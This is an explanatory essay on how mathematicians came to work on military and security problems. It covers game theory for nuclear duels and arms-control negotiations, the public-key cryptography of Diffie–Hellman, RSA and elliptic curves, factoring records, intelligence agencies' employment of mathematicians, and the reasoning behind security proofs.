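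A typical problem was a duel between a fighter and an atomic bomber. Each has one shot, hears the other's shot, and becomes more accurate as the range closes. The mathematicians counted only the chance of destroying the bomber, since one atomic bomb mattered far more than one fighter. If the fighter fires first, with chance a of hitting, it destroys the bomber with probability a. If the bomber fires first, with chance b of hitting, the fighter survives with probability 1 − b and can then close in until it cannot miss, so it destroys the bomber with probability 1 − b. The two probabilities of destroying the bomber are equal when a + b = 1, and neither side gains by planning to fire earlier or later. If the two are equally accurate, both should fire when each has an even chance of hitting.

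When neither side can hear the other fire, each should choose its moment at random. Soldiers sometimes worked out for themselves that they should be unpredictable. O'Neill describes British officers in Malaya whose convoys might face either an assault or sniping. The officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand and used a comrade's guess to choose the formation.

RAND's analysts turned from game theory to other methods for several reasons. Some problems went out of date, such as when to raise missiles out of their silos for firing, which they studied in the late 1950s. By 1962 the United States was deploying missiles that could be fired from inside. The Air Force also had to choose between weapons programmes on a peacetime budget, and linear programming and cost comparisons suited that task better than game theory. Games in which one side's gain is the other's loss survived as a special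 case of optimisation. Games with more players or with shared interests raised questions of trust and power. Military planners wanted to know how real opponents would decide, but they could learn little about this from the mathematics of the time.

O'Neill calls it a myth that game theory shaped American nuclear strategy, and he has good evidence, though many historians have written that it did. A survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. A strategist at the Hudson Institute, a leading centre for the subject, estimated that its reports filled twenty feet of shelf and that only a handful of pages dealt with any concept from game theory. In 1961 Patrick Blackett, who had led the British work against the U-boats, called the theory's influence "almost wholly detrimental". He argued that if it worked, investors and card players would already be using it.

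### The arms-control agency hires Mathematica

Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, and it looked like an excellent client for game theorists. Goodby, who worked there, describes a small agency with direct access to the president. A speaker in a 1969 oral history at the LBJ Presidential Library recalls that under President Johnson the agency was in touch with the White House almost daily when decisions were near. ACDA also helped prepare for the long disarmament conferences that met in Geneva every year.

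Herbert Scoville, a senior official at the agency, wanted game theorists to look at these negotiations. ACDA hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm that Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn had founded. In Hart (2005), *An Interview with Robert Aumann*, Aumann names nine members of the team for the main project, which began in 1965. Four of them later won the Nobel Prize in economics: Aumann, Gerard Debreu, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

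Aumann started as a pure mathematician and wrote his doctoral thesis on knots, which attracted him partly because they were "absolutely useless". He then joined an operations research group at Princeton, where he worked on a question from Bell Labs about how to defend a city against a squadron of aircraft that were mostly decoys. He remembered hearing about game theory from John Nash and learned just enough of it to work on the problem. By the time ACDA paid him, he had been a game theorist for about ten years.

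An earlier project, in 1964, dealt with inspections. Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests had stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. An inspector with a small quota has to decide which suspicious tremors to investigate. Suppose there will be two tremors and the treaty allows one inspection. If the inspector investigates the first tremor with probability p, a country that caused it by testing a bomb escapes detection with probability 1 − p. A country that waits, and tests only if the inspector has used up the quota, escapes detection with probability p. The inspector's best choice is p = 1/2. Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician on the project, showed that an inspector can gain by publicly committing to a strategy before seeing the evidence.

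### How to use a secret

The 1965 project concerned the Geneva negotiations themselves. Aumann and Maschler noticed that the two sides kept meeting, and that neither knew how many weapons the other had. Suppose American negotiators know that one of their missiles is unreliable. They would lose little by offering to scrap it, but the offer might reveal the fault and weaken their position in the next round. Aumann and Maschler studied how negotiators should use secret information when each move may reveal it.

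Aumann and Maschler studied this as a *repeated game with incomplete information*, in which people play the same game many times and at least one of them does not know which game it is. In the simplest version, a fair coin flip at the start determines whether the state is A or B, and only one player learns the result. In each round, the informed player chooses top or bottom while the opponent chooses left or right. The opponent sees the moves but not the payoffs, and loses whatever the informed player gains.

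| Informed player's move | State A, left | State A, right | State B, left | State B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed player does better to ignore the secret and choose at random than to play the only move that can win in each state, which is top in A and bottom in B. The opponent would soon notice that pattern and answer top with right and bottom with left, and the informed player would win nothing from then on. If the informed player chooses at random, half the moves could win whatever the opponent does, and the state is right for those moves half the time, so the average gain is 1/4 per round.

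If each 1 in the table becomes −1, a player who ignores the secret loses 1/4 per round. A player who uses it chooses bottom in state A and top in state B, and never loses. These choices reveal the state, but the opponent cannot use this information. The player should therefore reveal the secret and get 0 instead of −1/4.

A player sometimes does best by revealing only part of a secret. Suppose the opponent has three moves. Left gives the informed player 4 in state A and 0 in state B, and middle does the reverse. Right gives the informed player 2 for playing top in A or bottom in B, and −2 otherwise. If the informed player hides the secret, the opponent keeps choosing right, and the payoffs average 0. If the informed player reveals it, the opponent chooses middle in A and left in B, and the informed player again gets 0.

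But the informed player can instead pick one move at the start, with a 3/4 chance of picking the one that matches the state, and stick to it. An opponent who sees top then believes that A has a probability of 3/4. Left would give the informed player 3 on average, middle 1, and right 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1. The same holds for bottom with the states reversed. The informed player therefore averages at least 1 per round by choosing the misleading move with probability 1/4.

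Aumann and Maschler found a rule that covers all these cases. Let p be the probability the opponent gives to state A, and let u(p) be the value of one round if the informed player never uses the secret. In the first example u(p) = p(1 − p), and in the second it is −p(1 − p). The value of the long game is Cav u(p), where Cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph.)

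The informed player can reach this value by choosing an early move at random, with odds that depend on the state, and ignoring the state afterwards. The early move shifts the opponent's belief from p to one of two new beliefs, which must average to p, so the player's expected gain lies on the straight line between two points on the graph of u. In the first example, shifting the belief to 1/4 or 3/4 would give the player only 3/16, because the graph is concave and every line between two of its points runs below it. In the second, the line between the points at 0 and 1 runs above the graph, so the player gains more by revealing the state.

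The opponent can also stop the informed player from getting more. In the first example, if the informed player chooses top in a fraction x of the rounds, the opponent can choose left in a fraction 1 − x. The average loss is then x(1 − x) in either state, which is at most 1/4. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives a general proof along these lines, in which the opponent keeps adjusting to the informed player's past choices.

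Aumann sums up the theory by saying that in the long run "you cannot use information without revealing it". He adds that any such summary is misleading.

### What reached the negotiators

This theorem did not closely match the situation in Geneva. It assumes that only one side has a secret, whereas both governments had secrets. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) credits Aumann and Maschler with showing that the infinitely repeated game may have no value when both players have private information. The theorem also assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, although both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war. The team did study games with shared interests, where a player may want to reveal a secret but has to be believed. A negotiator would still have needed numbers for the payoffs and probabilities, and it is hard to see where they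 could have come from.

Near the end of Johnson's presidency, ACDA wrote its own history, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The account of scientific research has only one sentence on advanced mathematics, including game theory, describing it as a "relatively small but important part" of the work done outside the agency. It mentions no negotiating position that came from the mathematical work. But according to the history, the agency's technical staff studies laid the foundation for several American proposals and for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

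ACDA struggled to start outside studies in time for current negotiations, but had some success with contractors who could answer a specific question quickly. Computer models of a nuclear exchange also helped its staff judge how a limit on weapons would affect the military balance. The agency's political research drew complaints that it was too theoretical, and the agency shifted money towards current questions.

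The game theorists' reports were hard to get. Hart remembers enthusiasts passing around bootlegged mimeographed copies, and MIT Press did not publish them as a book until 1995. O'Neill concluded in 1990 that the work was too abstract to influence mainstream political analysis. Political scientists had only recently begun to use repeated games to study arms talks, and nobody had compared the mathematical models of bargaining with the behaviour of real negotiators. Aumann does not claim in his interview that the work was used, though he had good reason to mention it if it was. Military secrecy may conceal some use.

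*Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) Drawdown Analyses* describes a later study, prompted by a question in the treaty talks. The Soviet Union had asked for the American position on how fast each side should cut its weapons. Analysts built a linear programming model for each country and tested four sets of interim limits. The study had a client who needed an answer, and it used mathematics that was by then about forty years old.

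### Schelling's simpler games

Thomas Schelling, an economist, used much less mathematics. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* appeared in 1960, before ACDA existed. It discusses how two sides that both prefer peace might still go to war. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) illustrates this with a game. Each side gets 4 if both stay at peace and 2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0.

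A general who thinks the other side will attack with probability r can expect a payoff of 3 − r from attacking and 4 − 4r from waiting. Attacking is better if r is above 1/3, even though the general would rather have peace. Each side must also worry about how nervous the other is. Schelling compared this to an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. The burglar may want only to leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

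By this reasoning, a government that wants to prevent war should protect its missiles rather than its cities, because the other side gains less from a surprise attack if it cannot destroy the missiles that would be used to retaliate. Disarmament must also keep the two sides balanced at every stage. Schelling also showed that limiting one's own options can make a threat or promise believable. The same problem of credibility comes up in later work on cooperation between programs that read each other's code.

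The Academy says Schelling's books had a profound impact on military theorists and practitioners. It acknowledges that secrecy makes their effect on the superpowers hard to assess, but cites as a clue the prize he won in 1993 for research relevant to preventing nuclear war. This is weak evidence of influence on governments, though it is more than anyone has found for the Mathematica reports.

Schelling's influence is less clearly a success for game theory. O'Neill points out that Schelling's formal models were elementary, that other authors did not take them up for years, and that Schelling did not claim to derive his views on strategy from them. Aumann is more generous, and thinks that game-theoretic thinking influenced President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. They disagree partly over what counts as game theory, since O'Neill requires it to state its assumptions precisely and derive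 the best strategies. An official could follow the story of the burglar without any of this. In a 1980 preface, Schelling complained that game theorists had mostly stayed at the frontier of the mathematics, and that policy journals made little explicit use of even the elementary theory.

### Failed mission or slow investment

If the contracts were meant to help American negotiators, they probably failed. The agency had access to the president, the theorists were among the best in the world, and the problem was urgent, yet the work does not seem to have changed any decision. According to the publisher's synopsis of the 1995 book, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, research intended for the problem of gradual disarmament also soon became much more general.

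One can also see the contracts as a long-term investment in knowledge. They produced the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, which researchers are still developing. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends it to other ways of adding up payoffs over time. Harsanyi published his three papers on how to analyse games with incomplete information in 1967 and 1968, while he was working for ACDA through Mathematica. Game theorists had thought the problem of analysing such games insurmountable, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for 1994. Economists have since used his approach for questions such as how a government should deal with a company that knows its own costs better than officials do.

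It is harder to say how much of this the contracts caused. Harsanyi might have written his papers without them. Aumann shared the 2005 Nobel Prize with Schelling, but the Academy thought his most influential work was on long-term cooperation, which began with a 1959 paper, before ACDA existed. The contracts did bring these people together, and Aumann thinks another of his best-known ideas, correlated equilibrium, may owe something to the team's "very intense" meetings.

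Aumann argued in his Nobel lecture that studying conflicts case by case had not worked very well, and that people should instead study war as "pure, basic science", which might eventually lead to peace. He also tells a story about how the benefits of pure research can be delayed. Fifty years after he finished his theorem about knots, which had seemed useless, his grandson called him for help with knot theory. The grandson was learning it at medical school because the DNA in a cell can become knotted, which may lead to cancer.

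The story is a fair argument for supporting pure mathematics, but it does not help a funder with an emergency decide which theories to support, because the same argument could be made for any unused theory. Nobody paid Aumann to study knots in order to treat cancer, and nobody could have predicted in 1954 which theorems doctors would want. ACDA argued more modestly that it could not tell which measures the Soviet Union would suddenly want to discuss, so it wanted research on many of them in advance. This is reasonable for studies of how to verify a missile freeze, which a negotiator can use directly, but somebody still has to apply a theorem about repeated games before it is useful to a negotiator.

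Researchers eventually brought some of the theory back to arms control. O'Neill was optimistic in 1990 because the most suitable techniques, including games with incomplete information, were fairly new. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) used such games to study two countries that would both rather not arm, but each fear that the other might be the rare kind that always does. They found that this fear can make an arms race certain, but that talks can make one unlikely if countries that always arm are rare enough. Schelling had suspected something similar in 1960. By 2004, the United States and the Soviet Union had long since signed START, and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

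## Public-key cryptography and the number theorists

Number theorists, who study whole numbers, took up cryptography in the late 1970s without being hired to do so, whereas the American arms-control agency had to hire game theorists to work on its problem. American officials even tried to stop some of the new cryptography research from being published. By the 1990s number theory protected payments on the internet, although in 1940 the British number theorist G. H. Hardy had taken comfort in believing that it had no use in war.

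### Sharing a key with a stranger

When Diffie and Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which they sent by private courier or registered mail. This suited an embassy, but not a business that wanted to deal by computer with customers it had never met. A network of 1,000 people would need 499,500 keys delivered, one for each pair.

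Public-key cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods in which one key can be published while a matching key stays secret, so no courier has to deliver a secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the owner of the secret key can read it. These methods need a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo without extra information.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, did not have a complete system of this kind, and wrote that the problem was "still largely open". But they did have a way for two strangers to agree on a key in public. Suppose a customer and a bank work modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The customer secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The bank secretly picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder, 5. The customer raises 5 to the power 3 to get 125, which leaves 4. The bank raises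 8 to the power 4 to get 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent.

An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 5 has to work out which powers of 2 produced them. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy to solve modulo 11, but nobody knows a fast general method for an ordinary computer when the modulus is a well-chosen prime with hundreds of digits.

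Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had independently found a partial solution. One person sends a million puzzles, each hiding a different key and taking a million steps to solve. The other person solves one at random and announces its label. Each does about a million steps, but an eavesdropper has to solve half the puzzles on average to find the right one, which takes about 500 billion steps. Hellman later asked people to add Merkle's name to the Diffie–Hellman method and credited him with an equal part in inventing public-key cryptography. *Some Quotes* reproduces a review in which J. S. Joel "was unconvinced" by the techniques in the 1976 paper.

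### RSA with small numbers

In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found the missing public-key system, now known as RSA. Rivest and Shamir kept proposing schemes, and Adleman, the best number theorist of the three, broke them until they proposed one he could not break.

To make a key, the owner picks two primes, say p = 5 and q = 11, and multiplies them to get n = 55. The owner then calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 40 and picks two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40, such as e = 3 and d = 27, since 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. The owner publishes n = 55 and e = 3 and keeps d = 27 secret.

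Anyone can encrypt the message 2 as 2³ = 8. The owner decrypts it by raising 8 to the power 27 modulo 55. Repeated squaring makes this quick. Dividing by 55 each time, 8² leaves a remainder of 9, 8⁴ leaves 26, 8⁸ leaves 16 and 8¹⁶ leaves 36. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the owner multiplies 36 × 16 × 9 × 8 to get 41,472, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

This works because of a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. It implies that if a number shares no prime factor with 55, its 40th power leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 55. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 2 to the 81st power, which equals 2⁴⁰ × 2⁴⁰ × 2. Each 2⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, so the result is 2.

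The keys also work in the opposite order, which gives a signature. The owner signs the message 2 by calculating 2²⁷, which leaves 18. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 18 to get 5,832, which leaves 2. Only someone who knows 27 could easily have produced 18.

An attacker who can factor 55 into 5 and 11 can compute 40 and then the private exponent, 27. Factoring 55 is trivial, but real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. Nobody has proved that factoring the product of two such primes is hard, or that an attacker must factor it to read the messages. The next section covers what cryptographers can prove.

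### The same discovery at GCHQ

British government mathematicians had already found most of this. James Ellis worked for the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that supplied codes to the government and armed forces. He had read about a wartime Bell Labs idea for keeping telephone calls private by having the receiver add noise to the line and then subtract it. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the receiver does all the work and the sender needs no key. In 1970 Ellis showed that the same was possible in principle for written messages, but his scheme relied on large tables and was impractical.

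Ellis's colleagues looked for a practical version of his idea for about three years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had just arrived from graduate work in number theory, heard about the problem from a colleague. According to Singh (1999) in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, Cocks thought of multiplying primes and had essentially found RSA within half an hour. Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks, found the equivalent of the Diffie–Hellman exchange in 1974. The number theory was standard, so Cocks's speed was due in large part to Ellis, who had already turned a problem about couriers into a mathematical question.

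GCHQ had a use for the work because distributing keys to the armed forces was expensive. But the calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and secrecy kept outsiders from improving the method or selling it. The agency said nothing when the Americans published. In December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, it began to put a series of six papers online, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

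GCHQ's own papers are the main evidence for these dates. Schneier reports that experts consider the claims valid, and Diffie accepted that the GCHQ group had made the discovery in parallel. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency released two of Ellis's 1970 papers in 2016. GCHQ may have used the method more than it has admitted, but its work started no research field or industry. Secrecy gained the agency little time, since American academics had rediscovered all the group's results by 1977.

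### Trying to stop publication

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, to warn that publishing research on cryptography might break arms export law. He wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied having asked him to. In August Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and invited readers to write to MIT for the full paper. Thousands did, but MIT held back the copies for several months while it took legal advice, and then sent them out.

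Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman, a tenured professor, more easily than his students. At a conference that October, Hellman therefore presented the work that Merkle and another student, Stephen Pohlig, had planned to present. The government did not prosecute anyone. In 1978 it put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, one by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew both after public protests.

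The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, argued in public that some open research could damage national security. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials agreed to a voluntary system in which researchers would show the agency their papers before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Few authors took part, and the field kept growing.

The US government had more success controlling products. Until the late 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies often sold weaker versions abroad. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, Britain's GCHQ pressed for a ban on public-key encryption unless it held everyone's private keys, but Pessimists Archive is a campaigning newsletter and may overstate the proposal.

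Rivest, Shamir and Adleman patented RSA and founded a company in 1982 to sell it. Business was slow until web browsers adopted the method in the mid-1990s, nearly twenty years after the discovery. Online shops needed what Diffie and Hellman had described, a way to communicate securely with customers without sharing a secret key in advance.

### A question anyone could check

RSA gave number theorists a problem that could be stated in one sentence: given n, find p and q. They did not need a security clearance or any knowledge of codes to work on it. Anyone could check an answer by multiplying, and a good method could be published as mathematics. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's most prestigious journals, published Hendrik Lenstra's new way to factor numbers. Sequential testing, by contrast, had begun with a naval officer's complaint, which somebody had to translate into mathematics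 before mathematicians could work on it.

Mathematicians were also interested in factoring long before RSA. Pierre de Fermat knew in the seventeenth century that a difference of two squares splits into factors, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method* gives his example of 2,027,651,281, which is 44,021 × 46,061. Fermat's method starts from the first whole number above the square root of 2,027,651,281 and looks for a square that exceeds 2,027,651,281 by another square. It succeeds on the twelfth try, with 45,041² and 1,020². But the method is impractical for a large number whose factors are far apart.

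Carl Pomerance's *quadratic sieve* of 1981 builds the squares by multiplying smaller numbers together. To factor 1,817, the search starts just above its square root, where 43² − 1,817 = 32 and 47² − 1,817 = 392. Neither difference is a square, but 32 is 2⁵ and 392 is 2³ × 7², so their product is 2⁸ × 7², or 112². The square of 43 × 47 therefore equals 112² modulo 1,817. Since 43 × 47 = 2,021, which leaves a remainder of 204 when divided by 1,817, it follows that 1,817 divides 204² − 112² = 92 × 316. The largest factor that 92 and 1,817 share is 23, which gives 1,817 = 23 × 79.

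For a large number, the computer collects many differences with only small prime factors, then uses linear algebra to choose some whose product is a square. The sieve makes the collecting fast. Here 7 divides the difference for 44², so it also divides the differences for 51², 58² and the square of every seventh number after that, and the computer can mark them all without dividing.

In 1970 it was barely possible to factor a hard 20-digit number, Pomerance writes in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996). By 1980 an older method that used continued fractions had made it common to factor 50-digit numbers, and by 1990 the quadratic sieve had factored a number with 116 digits. The Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the sieve in 1984 with a plaque showing the factors of 2²⁵¹ − 1, which a Cray computer at Sandia National Laboratories had found in 32 hours. The association's president recalled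 that twenty years earlier, people had estimated that finding them would take about 10²⁰ years.

The best-known test was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that Gardner printed in his 1977 column with a coded message and an offer of $100. He reported an estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. A team factored it in April 1994 with the quadratic sieve, using calculations that about 600 volunteers contributed over the internet for eight months. The decoded message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

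By then John Pollard and others had developed the *number field sieve*. The quadratic sieve looks for numbers with only small prime factors among candidates roughly as large as the square root of n, and large numbers seldom qualify. The number field sieve searches among smaller numbers, according to the lecture slides *Sieve-based factoring*. It uses algebraic number fields, which extend ordinary arithmetic with the roots of polynomials and had long been central to pure number theory. By the usual formulas for running time, doubling the length of n from 129 digits to 258 multiplies the quadratic sieve's work by roughly 800 million, but the number field sieve's by only about 2.5 million. In 1996 the number field sieve factored a 130-digit challenge number in about 15 per cent of the time that Pomerance thought the quadratic sieve would have needed.

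The company that sold RSA published a list of challenge numbers in 1991, with cash prizes for factoring some of them. It stopped paying in 2007, but people kept factoring the numbers because the results show how long RSA keys should be. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary for updating key sizes.

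RSA-250 held the record until Eric Lu factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). The current record is RSA-896, a 270-digit number named for its length in bits, or binary digits. Weis (2026) gives the two factors in *RSA-896* and says he found them on 19 September with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that the work would have taken a single graphics processor about 30 years; it was spread over as many as 2,048 processors for ten days. The site attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics, and estimates that a typical 2,048-bit key would still take about 35 billion times as much work.

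### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1. The line through two points on the curve meets it again at a third point, and reflecting that third point in the horizontal axis gives the sum of the first two. Doubling a point uses the tangent instead. The formulas for these operations also work modulo a prime. Modulo 7, this curve contains P = (0, 1), and adding P to itself gives 2P = (2, 5), then 3P = (2, 2) and 4P = (0, 6). Number theorists had studied these curves for generations without thinking of cryptography.

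In the mid-1980s Lenstra used elliptic curves to factor numbers. To factor 55 by his method, one can take the curve y² = x³ + 9x − 9 and the point (1, 1), and calculate modulo 55 as if 55 were prime. Doubling the point gives (34, 21). Adding (1, 1) again means finding the slope of a line, which requires dividing by 34 − 1 = 33. That division is impossible modulo 55 because 33 and 55 share the factor 11, and the failure reveals this factor. If one curve doesn't work, one can try another. The method is especially good at finding small factors of large numbers.

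In 1985 Victor Miller at IBM and Neal Koblitz, a number theorist at the University of Washington, independently proposed replacing the powers in the Diffie–Hellman exchange with multiples of a point on an elliptic curve. The customer sends 3P, the bank sends 4P, and both can work out 12P. An eavesdropper must find how many copies of P make 3P. That is easy on a curve with five points, but the fast methods for ordinary discrete logarithms do not carry over to most elliptic curves. Keys can therefore be much shorter, with 256 bits giving about as much protection as 3,072 bits do in RSA.

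Koblitz knew about elliptic curves from his own research and saw a use for them after hearing of Lenstra's work. Nobody had assigned him the problem. Other number theorists then attacked his proposal and found special kinds of curve that were unsafe, which standards bodies excluded. The NSA promoted elliptic curves for government use from 2005. For about two decades, the work that appealed to pure mathematicians in this field also met the client's needs, mainly because any theorem about the curves might reveal a way to attack them.

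This openness may be ending. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of sensitive American systems to move to newer kinds of encryption faster, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, though nobody has confirmed this.

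The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer encryption standards, which rely on different mathematics. British officials say there is no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the chief technology officer of the NCSC, GCHQ's cybersecurity centre, called the discovery new and valid and said his agency had learned of it through classified channels.

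The companies have a better case for secrecy than the officials of 1977. Those officials discouraged people from publishing ways to protect messages, whereas the companies are withholding a way to attack them until users have had time to switch. The companies also quote the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But for now, outside mathematicians cannot check the result, and the problem attracted them partly because anyone could check the answers.

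### How the agencies keep mathematicians

Intelligence agencies cannot offer mathematicians the usual rewards, because secret theorems earn no public credit. Cocks waited 24 years for public credit for his work. The agencies have instead found ways to let mathematicians stay partly involved in ordinary mathematics.

Since the 1950s the NSA and its contractors have invited academics with security clearances to spend a summer on classified problems. A professor can take part and return to the university in the autumn having lost little research time. The agency also runs a summer programme for undergraduates, which lets it assess possible recruits early.

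The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that works for the government, opened a centre at Princeton at the end of the 1950s to do mathematical research for the NSA. Its first director was J. Barkley Rosser, the logician who later surveyed his colleagues about their unpublishable war work. Jim Simons, a geometer who joined in 1964, recalled that staff could spend up to half their time on their own mathematics. He used that time for some of his best-known work on minimal surfaces, the shapes that soap films make, while also breaking codes.

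In Britain, GCHQ and the University of Bristol set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research in 2005. Its research fellows typically hold three-year posts and spend half their time on classified work and half on research of their own choosing, which they can publish. A number theorist can therefore leave with publications and apply for an ordinary university job.

These arrangements have evidently suited enough mathematicians to last for decades. Outsiders, including the mathematicians' university colleagues, cannot tell how much the part-time work has achieved, because the agencies publish neither the problems nor the results. The agencies can at least find out whether a cipher has been broken, which gives them good feedback.

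### Objections after 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents copied by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They described the mass collection of telephone and internet records, much of it about people not suspected of anything. Some mathematicians concluded that their colleagues should stop helping the intelligence agencies. Alexander Beilinson of the University of Chicago urged the American Mathematical Society to cut its ties with the NSA, and compared working for the NSA to working for the KGB. In Britain, Tom Leinster of the University of Edinburgh argued in *New Scientist* in 2014 that mathematicians should consider refusing to cooperate with GCHQ, and that universities could decline to let staff work for it part-time.

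A more specific complaint concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator based on elliptic curves that was included in a federal standard in 2006. It used two fixed points, P and Q, on a curve. Anyone who knew a number k for which P = kQ could predict the generator's future output from a small sample, and so read messages that relied on it. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points, but the researchers could not tell whether the people who chose them knew such a number. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. For mathematicians who had joined the field to make communications secure, this was a worse betrayal than surveillance alone. The standards body soon advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

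The *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed a long exchange on the subject. Richard George, a retired NSA mathematician, replied that the agency also protects American communications and works under legal supervision. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable", but he did not say whether it had kept a secret key. Defenders of the agencies could also point to the Second World War, when few people thought it wrong to break German ciphers.

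The appeal to legal supervision became less convincing within months. In February 2015 a British tribunal ruled that GCHQ's access to some of the data the NSA had collected was unlawful until December 2014, because the public did not know what the safeguards were. In May an American appeals court found that Congress had never authorised the bulk collection of telephone records. The wartime comparison is also weak for people in part-time posts. Mathematicians at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, knew whose ciphers they were working on, while someone in a part-time post may see only an abstract problem and not know whose messages it concerns.

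## The dispute over security proofs in cryptography

A failed attempt to break a cryptographic system is weak evidence that the system is secure, because the next attacker may be cleverer. Since the early 1980s, many cryptographers have therefore tried to support their systems with *security proofs*, which show that breaking a system, in a stated model of attack, would also solve a problem believed to be hard. By 2004, about half the papers at the leading conferences took this approach, according to *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004). That year, two mathematicians began a public argument about whether such proofs misled the people who relied on them.

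### How a security proof works

RSA signatures are a fairly simple example. The signer makes a signature by raising a number to a secret power modulo n, and anyone can check it by raising the signature to the public power e modulo n. To sign a long message, the signer first applies a public *hash function*, which turns the message into a random-looking number, and signs that number.

The proof starts from a model of attack. The forger knows the public key, can ask the owner to sign any messages, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message the owner has not signed. The model also treats the hash function as a table of truly random numbers, in which everyone must look up each value. Cryptographers call this table a *random oracle*. It is an idealisation, since a real hash function is a fixed program.

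The hard problem is to take n, e and a random number y, and find a number whose eth power leaves the remainder y when divided by n. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for large n without the secret key.

The last part is the *reduction*, a method for turning any successful forger into a program that solves the hard problem. This solver receives y but not the secret key. It runs the forger and answers all the forger's requests. When the forger requests the hash of a message, the solver picks a random number r and gives r^e as the hash. With n = 55 and e = 3, it might pick 2 and answer 8. The 8 looks random to the forger, but the solver already has the matching signature, 2, and can provide it on request. For one message, chosen at random, the solver gives y as the hash instead. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is a number whose eth power is y, which solves the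 hard problem.

Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes a reduction as a simple "wrapper" around the attacker's program that uses it to solve a hard problem. If nobody can solve that problem, no such attacker can exist. Bellare also admits that the usual name, "provable security", is somewhat misleading, because the proof only passes on whatever security the hard problem has.

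### What the reduction loses

The solver succeeds only if the forger happens to choose the right message. If the forger has looked up q hashes, the chance of this is about 1 in q. Hashes are quick to compute, so a determined forger might compute 2⁶⁰ of them, and the solver would then have to run the forger about 2⁶⁰ times.

Cryptographers measure security in bits, and 128 bits means that the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Suppose the RSA problem has 128 bits of security and the reduction loses a factor of 2⁶⁰. The proof then rules out only forgers who need fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, because only they would yield a solver that breaks the 128-bit assumption. It therefore guarantees only 68 bits of security. A million processors, each doing a billion steps a second, would finish 2⁶⁸ steps in about three and a half days, but they would need about ten million billion years for 2¹²⁸.

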